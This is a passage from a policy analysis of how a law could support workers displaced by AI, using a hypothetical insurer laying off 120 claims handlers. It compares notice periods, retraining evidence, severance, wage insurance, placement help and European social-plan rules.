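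Ninety days' notice is worth less to a handler than it costs in pay. If the Swedish effect applied to handlers, the notice would spare each of them nearly two months without work, worth about $9,000. That is under a fifth of the estimated five-year loss of $48,000.

### Notice before or after deployment

The result of the Swedish calculation depends on whether the work runs out before the notice period ends. If workers have nothing to do during the extra 1.3 months, the lost output rises from 0.49 to 1.32 months' pay, which is more than the 1.16 they gain. If nobody stays longer than the work requires, the 0.38 cost of delay disappears and the net gain rises to 0.67, which is just statistically distinguishable from zero.

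An employer that plans to automate is well placed to avoid the delay. The appendix to the Swedish study calculates how a firm responds to a longer notice period as a worker's output declines. If output falls steadily, an extra month of notice leads the firm to tell the worker about 19 days earlier and keep them about 11 days longer. If output stays steady and then drops sharply, the firm tells the worker a full month earlier and keeps them no longer. A claims department with a fixed date for switching on an AI system looks more like the second case, since its handlers are fully useful until that date and barely needed after it.

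The date may not be fixed, though. The insurer might run the system on a small batch of claims for months before it knows whether it can cut 120 posts, 40 or none. It also needs experienced handlers to check the system's decisions during the trial, and early notice could lead them to lose interest or leave. If the law required individual notice before any trial, the insurer would have to warn people whose jobs might be safe. False alarms are already common. Fallick, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes*, matched WARN notices from five states to employment records, and their preliminary results show that many announced cuts never fully happened.

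If the insurer has to consult staff when it buys the system, the notice period can start later, once it has decided which posts to cut. No one could lose their job until the period ended. The law wouldn't need to forbid the insurer from switching the system on before then, because paying idle handlers is expensive enough to make most employers give notice before they switch it on. An employer that isn't sure the system works could still switch it on first and give notice later, and its handlers would get the same 90 days' pay with more time to look for work. The Swedish study doesn't show whether people search as successfully when they are paid but have no work to do.

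Ninety days is a reasonable minimum for a planned layoff of this kind. A longer legal period seems to produce longer notice. When New York raised its required notice from 60 days to 90 in 2009, typical notice rose by about as much, according to the Cleveland Fed study. The case for going well beyond 90 days is strongest for long-serving staff, who lose the most and resemble the workers in the Swedish study. A drafter could follow Swedish law and lengthen the period with service, perhaps to six months after ten years.

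However long the notice period is, handlers should be able to leave early without losing any other support they are owed. The Swedish workers with longer notice typically used only about half of the extra time before leaving. If the insurer could cancel a handler's remaining support because they left in week five, the handler would have a reason to turn down a good job and wait until week thirteen.

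## Deciding whether to require retraining

Retraining might replace skills that have lost their value, which notice doesn't do. Minnesota's SF 4576 would have required employers to pay for retraining. Two studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) came to opposite conclusions about whether retraining works. One put the programme's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant, while the other found that it raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 each.

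### The evaluation that found a loss

The US Department of Labor paid two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, to evaluate TAA as it operated under a 2002 law. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants in 26 states with other people who claimed unemployment benefits. Both groups had lost manufacturing jobs in 2005 and 2006, but the comparison group's employers had no approved TAA petition. The researchers matched participants with comparison workers of similar age, background and work history from the same or similar areas, and followed both groups for four years.

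TAA led to more training. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, against six weeks for the comparison group, and 51% earned a credential, against 21%. But in the fourth year they earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group, although they worked almost as many weeks.

Only 37% of the participants who trained for a particular occupation were working in it at the end of the study. The share was above half for those who trained as healthcare practitioners or for jobs in production or transport, but only about a third for office and administrative work, which is probably where many claims handlers would look first.

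*The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Dolfin and Schochet, 2012) converted these results into dollars. Society lost $53,802 per participant over the four years. Participants bore $26,837 of that, mainly because they earned less while they studied and had not caught up afterward. The remaining $26,965 fell on everyone else, and just over half of it was the cost of the programme. To recover their losses by retirement, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year on. Since they earned $3,300 less than that group in the fourth year, their annual earnings would have had to rise by more than $5,400 relative to the group's.

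The choice of comparison group matters a great deal because it makes TAA look worse than it was. TAA's extra income support started only when a worker's ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, and more than 90% of participants received it. Workers who found good jobs within three weeks therefore rarely became participants, but such workers did appear in the comparison group.

A second comparison used people who had used up all their unemployment benefits. The estimated loss to society fell to $27,494, and participants no longer earned less than the comparison group at the end of the four years. This comparison probably makes TAA look better than it is, because some participants used up their benefits only because they were taking a course that TAA paid for. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) treats the two results as lower and upper bounds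 on the programme's effect.

The timing was also unlucky. Many participants finished their courses during the Great Recession, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work before it began.

### The evaluation that found a gain

TAA investigators decided whether imports or offshoring had cost a group of workers their jobs, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Supervisors assigned cases mainly by who had time, so two similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions by chance. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used these chance differences to measure TAA's effects, with earnings records for about 300,000 workers who lost their jobs between 1990 and 2011.

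The method compares workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones. In simplified form, the effect of approval on earnings is

$$\beta = \frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta A}$$

$\Delta Y$ is the difference in average earnings between the two groups, and $\Delta A$ is the difference in the share of workers who won approval. When an investigator's overall approval rate was ten percentage points higher, a worker's chance of approval rose by about six points. Suppose workers sent to the more lenient investigator later earned $3,000 more on average. Only six in 100 of them owed their approval to the investigator, so the average gain for those six would be $3,000 divided by 0.06, or $50,000.

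This works only if lenient investigators did not receive workers who would have done better anyway. Supervisors also considered an investigator's experience with an industry when assigning cases, so Hyman compares workers within narrow industries. Within them, workers' earlier earnings, education and other characteristics barely predicted whether they got a lenient investigator.

Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they were about $50,000 ahead. About two thirds of the gain came from being employed more often and the rest from higher pay. A 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* reports the same total.

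The advantage shrank each year, and by the tenth year the two groups' annual earnings were the same. Hyman suspects that the new skills went out of date. Between 2001 and 2007, the occupations that TAA trainees most often aimed for included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator, all of which were vulnerable to better software. In states where courses ran longer than the national median, the gains did not fade. That suggests the gains from longer courses last longer, though states that pay for longer courses may also have better colleges or stronger job markets.

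Whether society gained from TAA depends on what it costs to raise the money. Taxes discourage some useful activity, so each dollar the government collects costs the economy more than a dollar. TAA's annual return to society was 17% if there is no extra cost, 9.1% if the extra cost is 25 cents per dollar, and zero if it is 75 cents. Requiring employers to fund retraining wouldn't need new taxes, but it could discourage hiring, so a drafter shouldn't assume the 17% return.

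### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most importantly in how they account for the ways people who use TAA are unlike people who don't. In Hyman's data, a conventional comparison found that approved workers earned about $960 a year less than rejected ones, but a comparison based on which investigator was assigned to each case found a large gain. The matched evaluation could balance age, schooling and past work, but not unrecorded differences, such as how hard a person's old skills were to sell.

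The recession explains some of the remaining difference. Everyone in the matched evaluation lost a job within the same two years, while Hyman's workers lost theirs over two decades, in good years and bad. The length of the follow-up probably matters less than it seems, because Hyman's approved workers were already ahead soon after their courses ended.

The studies also covered different workers. The matched evaluation included participants from all kinds of approved layoffs. Hyman's method measures the effect on borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would have approved and a strict one denied. Workers in those cases may have had more to gain from training than workers in an industry that imports had wiped out.

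Hyman's design is better for deciding whether TAA helped, but the size of the gain is hard to believe. The $50,000 is the gain per approved worker, and only 25% to 45% of eligible workers used TAA. If approval did nothing for the others, those who took part gained an average of $110,000 to $200,000, or four to seven years of their former pay. Few vocational courses raise earnings that much. Hyman takes the low take-up as a sign that the true benefit is larger than $50,000. It seems at least as likely that take-up was higher among the workers in this sample, or that the estimate is too high.

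Workers' own annual return on training was 49.5%, counting only the earnings they gave up to train as a cost. Hyman finds this puzzling, because many more people should have wanted training if it paid that well.

Location also matters for the invented insurer's handlers. Hyman found that gains were nearly twice as large in counties with high unemployment, where TAA led many workers to change industry or move away. The sample was mostly stand-alone manufacturing plants. A claims handler in a city with other office employers has more job options without a course, and may gain less from one.

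### Courses that pay and courses that don't

In *Estimating the returns to community college schooling for displaced workers* (2005), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed people in Washington State who had lost long-held jobs in the early 1990s, some of whom then enrolled at a community college. A year of study raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women.

A year of technical, maths or science courses raised earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women, while less technical courses did little or nothing. The study compared students' earnings with what they had earned before and with the earnings over time of people who did not enrol, but it couldn't rule out that more able or determined people chose the harder subjects.

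Suppose a handler would otherwise take a new job at $50,400, $9,600 below the old salary. A gain of 9% to 13% would add $4,500 to $6,600 a year, or roughly half to two thirds of the loss. But taking nine months off work to study would cost up to $37,800 in pay. With another $7,500 for tuition, the handler would need about eight years to break even on a gain of $5,500 a year. That may suit a 35-year-old but not someone of 60. If the handler would have been unemployed for several of those months anyway, the course would pay off sooner.

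Age mattered in the TAA evaluation as well. By the end of the four years, younger participants had roughly caught up with their comparison group, while older ones were still behind.

The randomised evidence on ordinary public training is discouraging. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the Workforce Investment Act, which funded most federal job training until 2014. In 28 local areas, a lottery gave people access to basic information only, information and help from staff, or both of these plus money for training. Help from staff raised earnings, but adding the training money produced no clear further gain within 30 months.

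The trial's result is weaker evidence against training than it sounds. Many people without access to the programme's training money found a course elsewhere, so the difference in training between the groups was smaller than intended. Two and a half years is also a short time to judge a course that may take a year. The trial does show that offering to pay for a course adds little when workers can already get training elsewhere.

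Some randomised trials have found large earnings gains. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) reviews trials of programmes that prepare people for specific jobs in one industry, such as IT support or healthcare. Earnings rose by roughly an eighth to a third after training, and the gains lasted for years in several of the trials. Participants earned more mainly because they got into better-paid occupations and industries, not just because more of them found work.

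Besides paying for classes, these programmes had staff who knew local employers, chose skills those employers wanted, taught people how to behave at interviews and at work, and helped them with problems such as childcare. The programmes also screened applicants and turned many away. A law that gives every displaced worker a right to train can't include this screening without excluding people it is supposed to help.

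Most of the trainees were also low-wage workers, many of them young or with little steady work history, rather than long-serving employees who had lost well-paid jobs. An entry-level IT job that raises pay from $20,000 to $26,000 a year is a large gain for a low-wage worker but would be a steep pay cut for a handler earning $60,000. The trials show that well-designed training can work, but they don't show how much it would reduce the handler's loss.

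### What European studies add

The strongest European study uses an approach much like Hyman's. In *What Works for the Unemployed?*, Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2023) used the fact that Danish job centres assign people to caseworkers more or less at random, and that some caseworkers send far more people to classroom courses than others. Classroom training raised employment by about a quarter two years after people lost their jobs. The benefit came from completing the course, which helped people change occupation. Workers whose old jobs were exposed to offshoring gained the most.

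A conventional comparison of Danes who did and did not attend courses made training look much worse, as a similar comparison did with the TAA data. Two studies that rely on chance, in different countries and decades, therefore suggest that simpler comparisons understate how much training helps people in declining occupations. An American employer's course might not have the same effect, though, because Denmark has more generous unemployment benefits than the US and spends far more on training.

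An Austrian programme is closer to a transition obligation. When the state steel industry cut jobs in the late 1980s, companies and workers helped pay for a foundation that gave displaced steelworkers career guidance, retraining and help finding work. Participants had time to decide what to study before they began. Winter-Ebmer (2006), in *Coping with a structural crisis*, found that people who joined had higher pay and worked more over the next five years than similar workers who didn't. Joining was voluntary, so some of the difference may reflect who chose to join.

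Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of programmes for the unemployed in different countries and found that training typically shows little benefit in the first year and more after two or three. Training will therefore tend to look like a failure if the evaluation stops after a year.

### Trainees from jobs exposed to AI

Nearly all of this evidence predates modern AI. Two newer studies use records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which replaced the Workforce Investment Act in 2014, and they leave quite different impressions.

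In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) analysed 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023. They scored each one from −1 to 1, with half the weight on the change in wages and half on whether the new job involved less routine work. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. Where the records were complete enough to tell, 45% of people returned to their previous industry and 27% to their previous occupation.

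We can learn little about retraining from these figures, because only about 5% of participants received any. The rest mostly got help looking for work. The scores also leave out people who had no job afterward, which makes the programme look better than it was. Moving out of routine work doesn't necessarily protect anyone from AI, which can also do much non-routine work.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) covers only people who trained. A revised version covers 1.9 million training spells from 2012 to 2024 and compares trainees with similar people who asked the same public services for help but received only job-search assistance. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. The gains came mainly from moving into less exposed occupations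 and, to a lesser extent, from courses that taught skills that complement AI.

If the gain of $3,000 a quarter lasted, it would come to $12,000 a year, more than the $9,600 a handler might still be losing in year five. The trainees also resemble claims staff more than TAA's factory workers do, since the most exposed group included many former customer service representatives and office clerks.

The first draft, from August 2025, differed from the revision. In it, Hyman and colleagues reported an average gain of $1,470 a quarter for AI-exposed workers over 2012–2023. They linked the larger gains in recent years to a tight labour market, in which employers had to hire people they would normally have passed over. Workers who trained for highly exposed occupations gained about $1,040, or 29% less than the average. They also found that most trainees ended up in jobs at least as exposed as the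 ones they had left. This is consistent with the revised explanation if the people who moved to less exposed work gained much more than the rest.

The difference matters to a drafter because if the gains depend on a shortage of workers, they could disappear in a recession, when layoffs are most common. But Hyman's TAA study found larger gains where unemployment was high, so researchers don't yet know in which conditions retraining works best. If the gains depend on moving to less exposed work, they will last only as long as AI can't do that work. The data end in 2024, and AI can do much more now than it could then.

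In the draft study, Hyman and colleagues paired each trainee with someone who left the public programme in the same year and came from the same broad group of occupations, with a similar level of AI exposure. They then looked for the closest match in age, sex, race, education, income and location. The two groups' earnings before the programme were very similar even though the researchers had not matched on them, which is reassuring.

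Matching still can't rule out differences that the records don't show. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may favour people who seem motivated or who already have an employer waiting for them to qualify. The draft treats these decisions as a source of random variation because applicants can't simply choose to train. But a caseworker who is good at spotting who is likely to succeed would make training look more effective than it is.

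The draft's main results have other gaps. They use 108,215 training spells, about 6% of the total, because most records lack an occupation code or other details. They include only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before and after the programme, although relaxing that rule barely changed the result. Three quarters is too short to see whether the gains fade as TAA's did. The estimates also start when people leave the programme, so they don't subtract the pay trainees gave up while studying.

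### Who chooses the course

TAA left the choice of training to workers, with advice from local career centres. Some chose well, but others trained for occupations that were already shrinking. Men's clothing workers, for example, often retrained as sewing-machine operators. Choosing is difficult. Jacobs and Canedy cite research that found more than 75,000 eligible programmes in the public system and no comparable information about how their students fared.

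An employer would often choose a worse course, because it pays for the training but gains nothing when a former employee does well. The hypothetical insurer could meet a loosely worded duty by giving all 120 handlers the same cheap online course. A union or public agency has less reason to do that, but it doesn't know what each handler wants or can do.

The better rule lets workers choose from courses whose providers publish graduates' employment and earnings, and requires the employer to pay for career advice before they choose. D'Amico and Schochet report that TAA trainees who had a career assessment before enrolling were more likely to find work in the field they trained for. The comparison doesn't prove that the assessment was the reason, but an hour or two with an adviser is a small expense next to a wasted year of training.

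Nobody should have to enrol in retraining to keep other support. A 60-year-old handler, or one with a job offer, may be right to refuse a course. TAA tied most of its income support to training. It offered waivers to people with a good reason not to train, and state officials spent a lot of time on the waiver paperwork.

### When an employer's own training counts

Training that involves employers has some of the best results. Jacobs and Canedy found that apprenticeships had the highest success rate of any type of WIOA training, and the sector programmes worked closely with companies that were hiring. But apprentices have a job from the first day, and employers choose whom to take on, so training doesn't explain all of their success. This kind of training is also rare, which limits the evidence. Apprenticeships made up just 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24, and less than 1% of TAA participants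 trained at work.

The hypothetical insurer would be training people it is letting go. A course in its own claims system would be nearly worthless to a handler who is about to leave, though it could be very useful to one who is moving to a job supervising the system. An employer's own training should therefore count only if it leads to a job the employer has already offered at similar pay, or to a qualification that other employers recognise. A course run by another company that has agreed to hire those who pass should also count.

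### Whether 90 days is enough

The table compares the 90 days that SF 4576 allowed for a course with programmes that researchers have tested.

| Programme | Time in training | Trainees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAA, Schochet and colleagues | 49 weeks on average | displaced factory workers | earnings $3,300 lower in year four |
| TAA, Hyman | usually up to two years | displaced factory workers | $50,000 more over ten years |
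| Washington community colleges | per academic year | long-serving displaced workers | earnings 9% to 13% higher |
| Per Scholas, a sector programme for IT support | about 15 weeks | mostly low-wage workers | large gains in randomised trials |
| SF 4576 | at most 13 weeks | anyone displaced by automation | untested |

Per Scholas, a New York charity, shows that a course of about this length can work. But the charity selects its students, prepares them for one kind of job and has employers ready to interview them, none of which SF 4576 would have required. A 13-week course chosen in a hurry from a state list looks more like the ordinary public training that has produced much weaker results.

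The deadline is a problem in itself. TAA's 2002 rules generally gave workers up to 16 weeks after a layoff to enrol, and some officials thought even this rushed people into poor choices. Congress relaxed that deadline in 2009. Under SF 4576, a handler would have had to choose a course, wait for it to start and finish it in less time than TAA allowed for enrolment, and many college courses wouldn't have started within that time.

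Starting training quickly seems to help once a worker knows what to study. D'Amico and Schochet found that TAA trainees who started sooner did better, while course length made no clear difference. The early starters may simply have been better organised, and Hyman's evidence from states with longer courses suggests that length does matter. Because the evidence on length is mixed, a drafter has no good reason to set a minimum, but should avoid a maximum that excludes a full academic year.

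The insurer's handlers also can't study full time during the 90 days' notice if they are still settling claims, and notice costs the insurer far more if they stop. An employer that must provide both notice and a course will be tempted to offer evening classes, which people with children may not be able to attend.

A better rule would separate the training from the notice period. The insurer could owe each handler a training credit of up to, say, $15,000 for any approved course that starts within a year of the dismissal. About half of the workers eligible for TAA used one of its main benefits, and about half of those took a course that TAA paid for. At that rate, about 30 of the 120 handlers would train, and their credits would cost the insurer at most $450,000, which it saves in wages in just over three weeks.

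Handlers would find rent and food harder to pay for than tuition. TAA typically spent about $7,500 a year on a trainee's course and $15,000 on income support, and participants still had less total income over four years than the comparison group. Unless handlers receive some income after the notice period ends, the credit would mostly go to those with savings or a working partner.

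## Choosing between severance, wage insurance and job placement

If a claims handler has no new job when the notice period ends, the insurer could pay severance, provide wage insurance, or hire a firm to help with the job search. Severance makes it easier to turn down a poor offer. Wage insurance makes such an offer more attractive by temporarily covering part of the gap between the old wage and a lower new one. Placement help may bring more offers.

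### Severance and the length of the search

For jobs that began before 2003, Austrian employers owed two months' pay to most workers they dismissed after three years' service, and nothing to those they dismissed sooner. The amount rose in steps to 12 months' pay after 25 years. In 2007 Card, Chetty and Weber compared workers on either side of the three-year cutoff and found that the payment cut the rate at which people found jobs by 8% to 12%. The longer search didn't lead to noticeably better jobs.

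*Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* (2012) found that in Norway, a payment worth about 1.2 months' earnings lowered the share of people back in work after a year by seven percentage points. The effect was smaller for wealthier people, which suggests that some workers rush into a job because they are short of cash, and that severance lets them wait. The Swedish study of notice also found that severance delayed work, without raising later pay.

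Severance can also help people find jobs farther away. Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer (2026), in *Mitigating Mobility Frictions*, used the same Austrian cutoff and found that the payment increased the distance between workers' old and new employers by about 10%, or only about six kilometres on average. But it also raised the chance of taking a job in another province by about two percentage points. Low-paid workers and people in regions with high unemployment responded most.

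A service threshold for severance might tempt employers to dismiss people just before they qualify. Austrian job endings jumped just before the three-year mark, but also before two and four years. The jumps disappeared once Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer left out jobs that had lasted a whole number of years, which were probably fixed-term contracts.

Many people spend a lump sum quickly. In *Job Displacement Insurance and the Lack of Consumption Smoothing*, Gerard and Naritomi found that Brazilian workers who received both severance and unemployment benefits spent 35% more when they lost their jobs, but their spending fell to 17% below its pre-layoff level after the benefits ended. Paying in instalments may help. In *Mitigating the Consequences of Job Loss in Lower-Income Countries*, Abebe, Gerard and Caria (2026) studied women in Ethiopia who lost factory jobs after a tariff increase. The research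 centre IGC reports that the team followed 1,410 displaced workers for 13 months and gave some of them extra money, either as a lump sum or in monthly instalments of the same total value. The lump sum led to early spending and persistently lower employment, while the instalments kept spending steadier and did not reduce employment.

An American claims handler has more savings and better job prospects than an Ethiopian factory worker, so the effect may be smaller. But instalments cost the insurer no more than a lump sum. A drafter could make instalments the default and let a handler who needs to move house take the lump sum instead.

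### How wage insurance changes the search

If a worker earned $w_0$ before and takes a job at a lower wage $w$, wage insurance raises the new job's value to

$$\tilde{w} = w + \phi\,(w_0 - w)$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the gap that it covers. With a share of one half, a $45,000 job is worth $52,500 a year to a handler who used to earn $60,000. Holding out for a $50,000 job would gain the handler only $2,500 a year instead of $5,000. The handler therefore has less reason to wait and more reason to search hard, since even a modest offer is worth having.

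From 2009, TAA offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000, and from 2011 it excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. The two years began when the worker started a job or used up ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever came first, so a search that outlasted those benefits shortened the time left to receive payments.

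*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers with approved TAA petitions who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the age at which they become eligible for wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the study makes the same comparison among workers whose petitions officials rejected. They faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance at any age. Two years after the job loss, employment was 8.8 percentage points higher just above age 50 in the approved group and 7.7 points lower in the rejected group. The difference, about 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance.

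Over the first two years, the estimates range from 8 to 17 percentage points. Leibenluft reports them as percentages, which would make the effect smaller. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner. Not counting the top-ups, they earned $18,260 more over four years, 27% above the $68,630 that workers just under 50 earned. Their new jobs paid no less, probably because offers get worse the longer someone is out of work, so returning early made up for being less choosy.

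Nearly half of the 16.5 points comes from the drop in the rejected group, so the result depends on whether approved workers would have had a similar drop without wage insurance. A test at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change, suggests that they would. Approved workers' employment fell at that age by about as much as rejected workers' had at 50. The main estimate also leaves out firms where Hyman and colleagues expected few people to use the scheme. The four-year gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how strictly they excluded these firms.

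An earlier study of Virginia by much the same team, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), looks less favourable to wage insurance. It found similar long-run earnings among people in their late forties and people aged 50 to 54, 30% of whom took wage insurance. But employment after a layoff declines with age, so comparing such broad age groups hides some of the benefit. Most of the younger group took TAA training, so the similar earnings may mean that both kinds of help worked.

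Wage insurance did less well in Canada and Germany, where the rules discouraged people from using it. A Canadian trial covered 75% of the drop in wages but required a full-time job within 26 weeks. German workers had to apply before they started the new job. More than 30% of the workers in the US Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program who found work while eligible took longer than 26 weeks, so a deadline like Canada's would have excluded them. Even under TAA, only about half of eligible workers in a survey knew the scheme existed.

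TAA's $50,000 pay limit would also suit the invented insurer poorly. A handler with the estimated loss of $9,600 a year would earn $50,400, which is $400 too much to qualify for the top-up. A handler who took a $54,000 job would receive less over two years than one who took a $50,000 job and the top-up. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people aimed for wages just under the limit, but a drafter can avoid the problem by setting the top-up as a share of the gap between old and new pay, with no limit on what the new job pays.

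### Who keeps the savings

TAA's wage insurance saved the government an estimated $10,818 per eligible worker before program costs. Slightly over half of this came from lower unemployment benefits and the rest from tax on higher earnings. The top-ups cost about $2,970 per eligible worker and administration $149, leaving the government a net gain of about $7,700.

An employer that had to pay for the scheme would not receive that surplus. At the same averages, covering all 120 handlers would cost the insurer $374,000, while the government would gain about $1.3 million. The handlers would still earn more, so the scheme could be good for society. If the insurer also had to reimburse the unemployment benefits its former staff drew, as under a full layoff tax, it would keep the part of the savings that came from their returning to work sooner. Otherwise, the state could refund the insurer part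 of each top-up.

The savings would probably be smaller for claims handlers than for TAA workers, who could draw income support for much longer than the usual 26 weeks. If an ordinary worker finds a job after 12 months instead of 15, the state saves nothing on benefits, because they have already run out.

A wage insurance scheme larger than the one under TAA could also change the local labour market. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible under TAA, and employers didn't know who they were. If 120 handlers from one office all had wage insurance, local insurers would soon find out and might offer them lower wages. The handlers might also take jobs that other people would have had.

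### Placement help and other job seekers

A handler with eight years' service may not have written a job application in that time. *Does Training Work for Displaced Workers?* (Leigh, 1990) reviewed nine programmes and projects and concluded that help with job searching should be the core of support for displaced workers. This help was cheap, improved employment and earnings, and reduced spending on benefits, while the evidence for training was unclear. The newer evidence on training is better, but the lottery study of US public services also found that staff help raised earnings.

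Studies like these usually compare people who get help with people who don't. If a helped worker takes a job that someone in the comparison group would have had, the programme looks successful although no more people are working. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues designed an experiment in France to detect this (*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, 2013). They assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to help, from none to all, then chose at random who would get it. If placement only redistributes jobs, people without help should do worse where many others get it than where nobody does.

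Crépon and colleagues found that a job placement programme for young, educated job seekers helped them partly at the expense of others. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job, but the gain was temporary. The harm to other job seekers was greatest in weak labour markets and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. Overall, the programme had very little net benefit.

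The insurer's handlers would be in a similar position if 120 of them applied for the same few claims jobs nearby. Placement help is more likely to produce a net gain when it gets people into occupations that are short of staff or finds them vacancies they would have missed. Even when the net gain is small, the help may still be fair to the handlers, because they didn't choose to compete for those jobs.

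### One handler's two years

In this invented example, a handler without help would search for six months and then take a job paying $45,000. Unemployment benefits replace half the old salary for up to six months. Severance is two months' pay, or $10,000, and lengthens the search by a month, which is between the Austrian and Swedish results. Wage insurance follows TAA's rules and shortens the search by a month, because workers eligible for it under TAA spent about a sixth less time out of work. Placement help costs $2,000 and also shortens the search by a month, but both figures are guesses.

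| Help | Months without work | Wages and benefits over two years | Payment from the insurer | Handler's total | Insurer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | $82,500 | none | $82,500 | none |
| Severance | 7 | $78,750 | $10,000 | $88,750 | $10,000 |
| Wage insurance | 5 | $83,750 | $10,000 | $93,750 | $10,000 |
| Placement help | 5 | $83,750 | none | $83,750 | $2,000 |

The old job would have paid $120,000 over the same two years, so even wage insurance leaves the handler $26,250 short. It leaves the handler $5,000 better off than severance because the handler works two months more, earning $7,500 more in wages and receiving $2,500 less in benefits.

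The ranking changes for other handlers. A handler who quickly finds another $60,000 job gets $10,000 from severance and nothing from wage insurance. One who never finds work also gets nothing from wage insurance, though that person may need money most. About a fifth of the TAA workers just under 50 had no recorded job in the four years after they lost theirs, and wage insurance didn't reduce that share.

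### A package for 120 handlers

Ninety days' pay for all 120 handlers comes to $1.8 million, and $10,000 of training for each adds $1.2 million. The insurer would pay about $3 million in total and recover it from five months of saved wages.

The employer would probably lose much less than that. If it gives notice while it still needs the handlers and only 30 of them train, the total falls to about $960,000, but the other 90 get nothing beyond their notice.

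The training money could help more of them if they could take it in other forms:

- Severance suits a 62-year-old with long service who may never work again, or anyone who needs cash to move. A common German formula, half a month's pay per year of service, would give a handler with eight years $20,000.
- Wage insurance suits a handler in their fifties who can find work soon but at lower pay. It follows the actual loss, so nobody has to guess the loss from age or service. The evidence for it comes from people around 50, and younger workers might respond differently.
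- A course suits a younger handler who wants to leave claims work.
- Placement help may be enough for a recent hire with skills that other employers want, who has lost little by leaving.

Leibenluft argues that workers displaced by AI should be able to decide for themselves what to do next. The Ethiopian workers also differed in how they wanted to receive their money. Letting handlers choose between severance, wage insurance and job placement allows them to use what they know about their own savings, health and prospects, which the insurer and the legislature mostly don't know.

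If a handler can choose between $10,000 in cash and wage insurance worth at most $10,000, the cash is always at least as good, so wage insurance has to offer more to people who expect a large pay cut. The insurer could offer $7,500 in cash, up to $10,000 for a course, or half of any pay gap for two years, up to $15,000. Half the gap over two years equals one year's gap, so for a handler who earned $60,000, wage insurance pays more than the cash if the new job pays less than $52,500.

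If 30 handlers train, 45 take cash and 45 take wage insurance with an average pay gap of $12,000, the menu costs just under $1.2 million. The package still comes to about $3 million. Placement help for everyone would add $240,000 at the assumed price, equal to about 12 days of saved wages.

Handlers also need time to choose, because few will know on their last day what their next job will pay. Before 2009, TAA made workers choose between wage insurance and training, and gave those who wanted wage insurance 26 weeks to find a job. Few workers used the insurance. Handlers could instead have until their unemployment benefits end to decide. Leaving the cash available that long weakens the incentive to take a lower-paid job, but forcing an early choice would leave more people with the wrong kind of help.

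## Letting workers negotiate the package: German and French social plans

A legislature can write a package like the $3 million one into law, or it can require the insurer to negotiate one with its staff. Negotiators know which handlers could do other work and what the insurer can afford. But talks take time, and the law has to specify what happens if they fail. European countries have decades of experience with both problems.

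### The European minimum

The European Union's *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (1998) covers dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual worker, and lets each country choose between two thresholds. At a site with 300 or more workers, the first is 30 dismissals within 30 days. The second is 20 dismissals within 90 days, whatever the size of the site. The invented insurer would reach either threshold if it dismissed 120 handlers together, but only the 90-day threshold if it dismissed ten a month.

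An employer considering layoffs on this scale must consult workers' representatives "in good time with a view to reaching an agreement". The talks must cover ways to avoid dismissals and to help workers with redeployment or retraining. The employer must explain in writing why it plans the cuts, how many people they affect, when they will happen and how it will choose who goes. It must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals can't take effect until at least 30 days later. A subsidiary must meet these duties even if its parent company made the decision and didn't share the details.

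The directive doesn't require the two sides to agree, and it sets no minimum payment. The insurer could consult properly, reject every proposal and dismiss all 120 handlers. Germany and France go further. In Germany an outside panel can impose a financial settlement, and in France the employer can't dismiss anyone until officials approve its plan.

### Germany's social plans

The German rules are in the Works Constitution Act, which the legal database juris publishes in English. They depend on a works council, which staff can elect in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, though many never do. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) reports that about 41% of German workers had one in 2015, from 9% in workplaces with five to 50 staff to 89% in those with more than 500.

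If the insurer were German and had a works council, it would have to take these steps:

1. While it is still planning the AI system, it tells the works council and discusses the effects on people's work. The Act mentions AI by name here.
2. It consults the works council on any change that could seriously harm a large part of the staff. This duty applies to companies with more than 20 employees. Large staff cuts count as such a change, and so does the "introduction of entirely new work methods and production processes".
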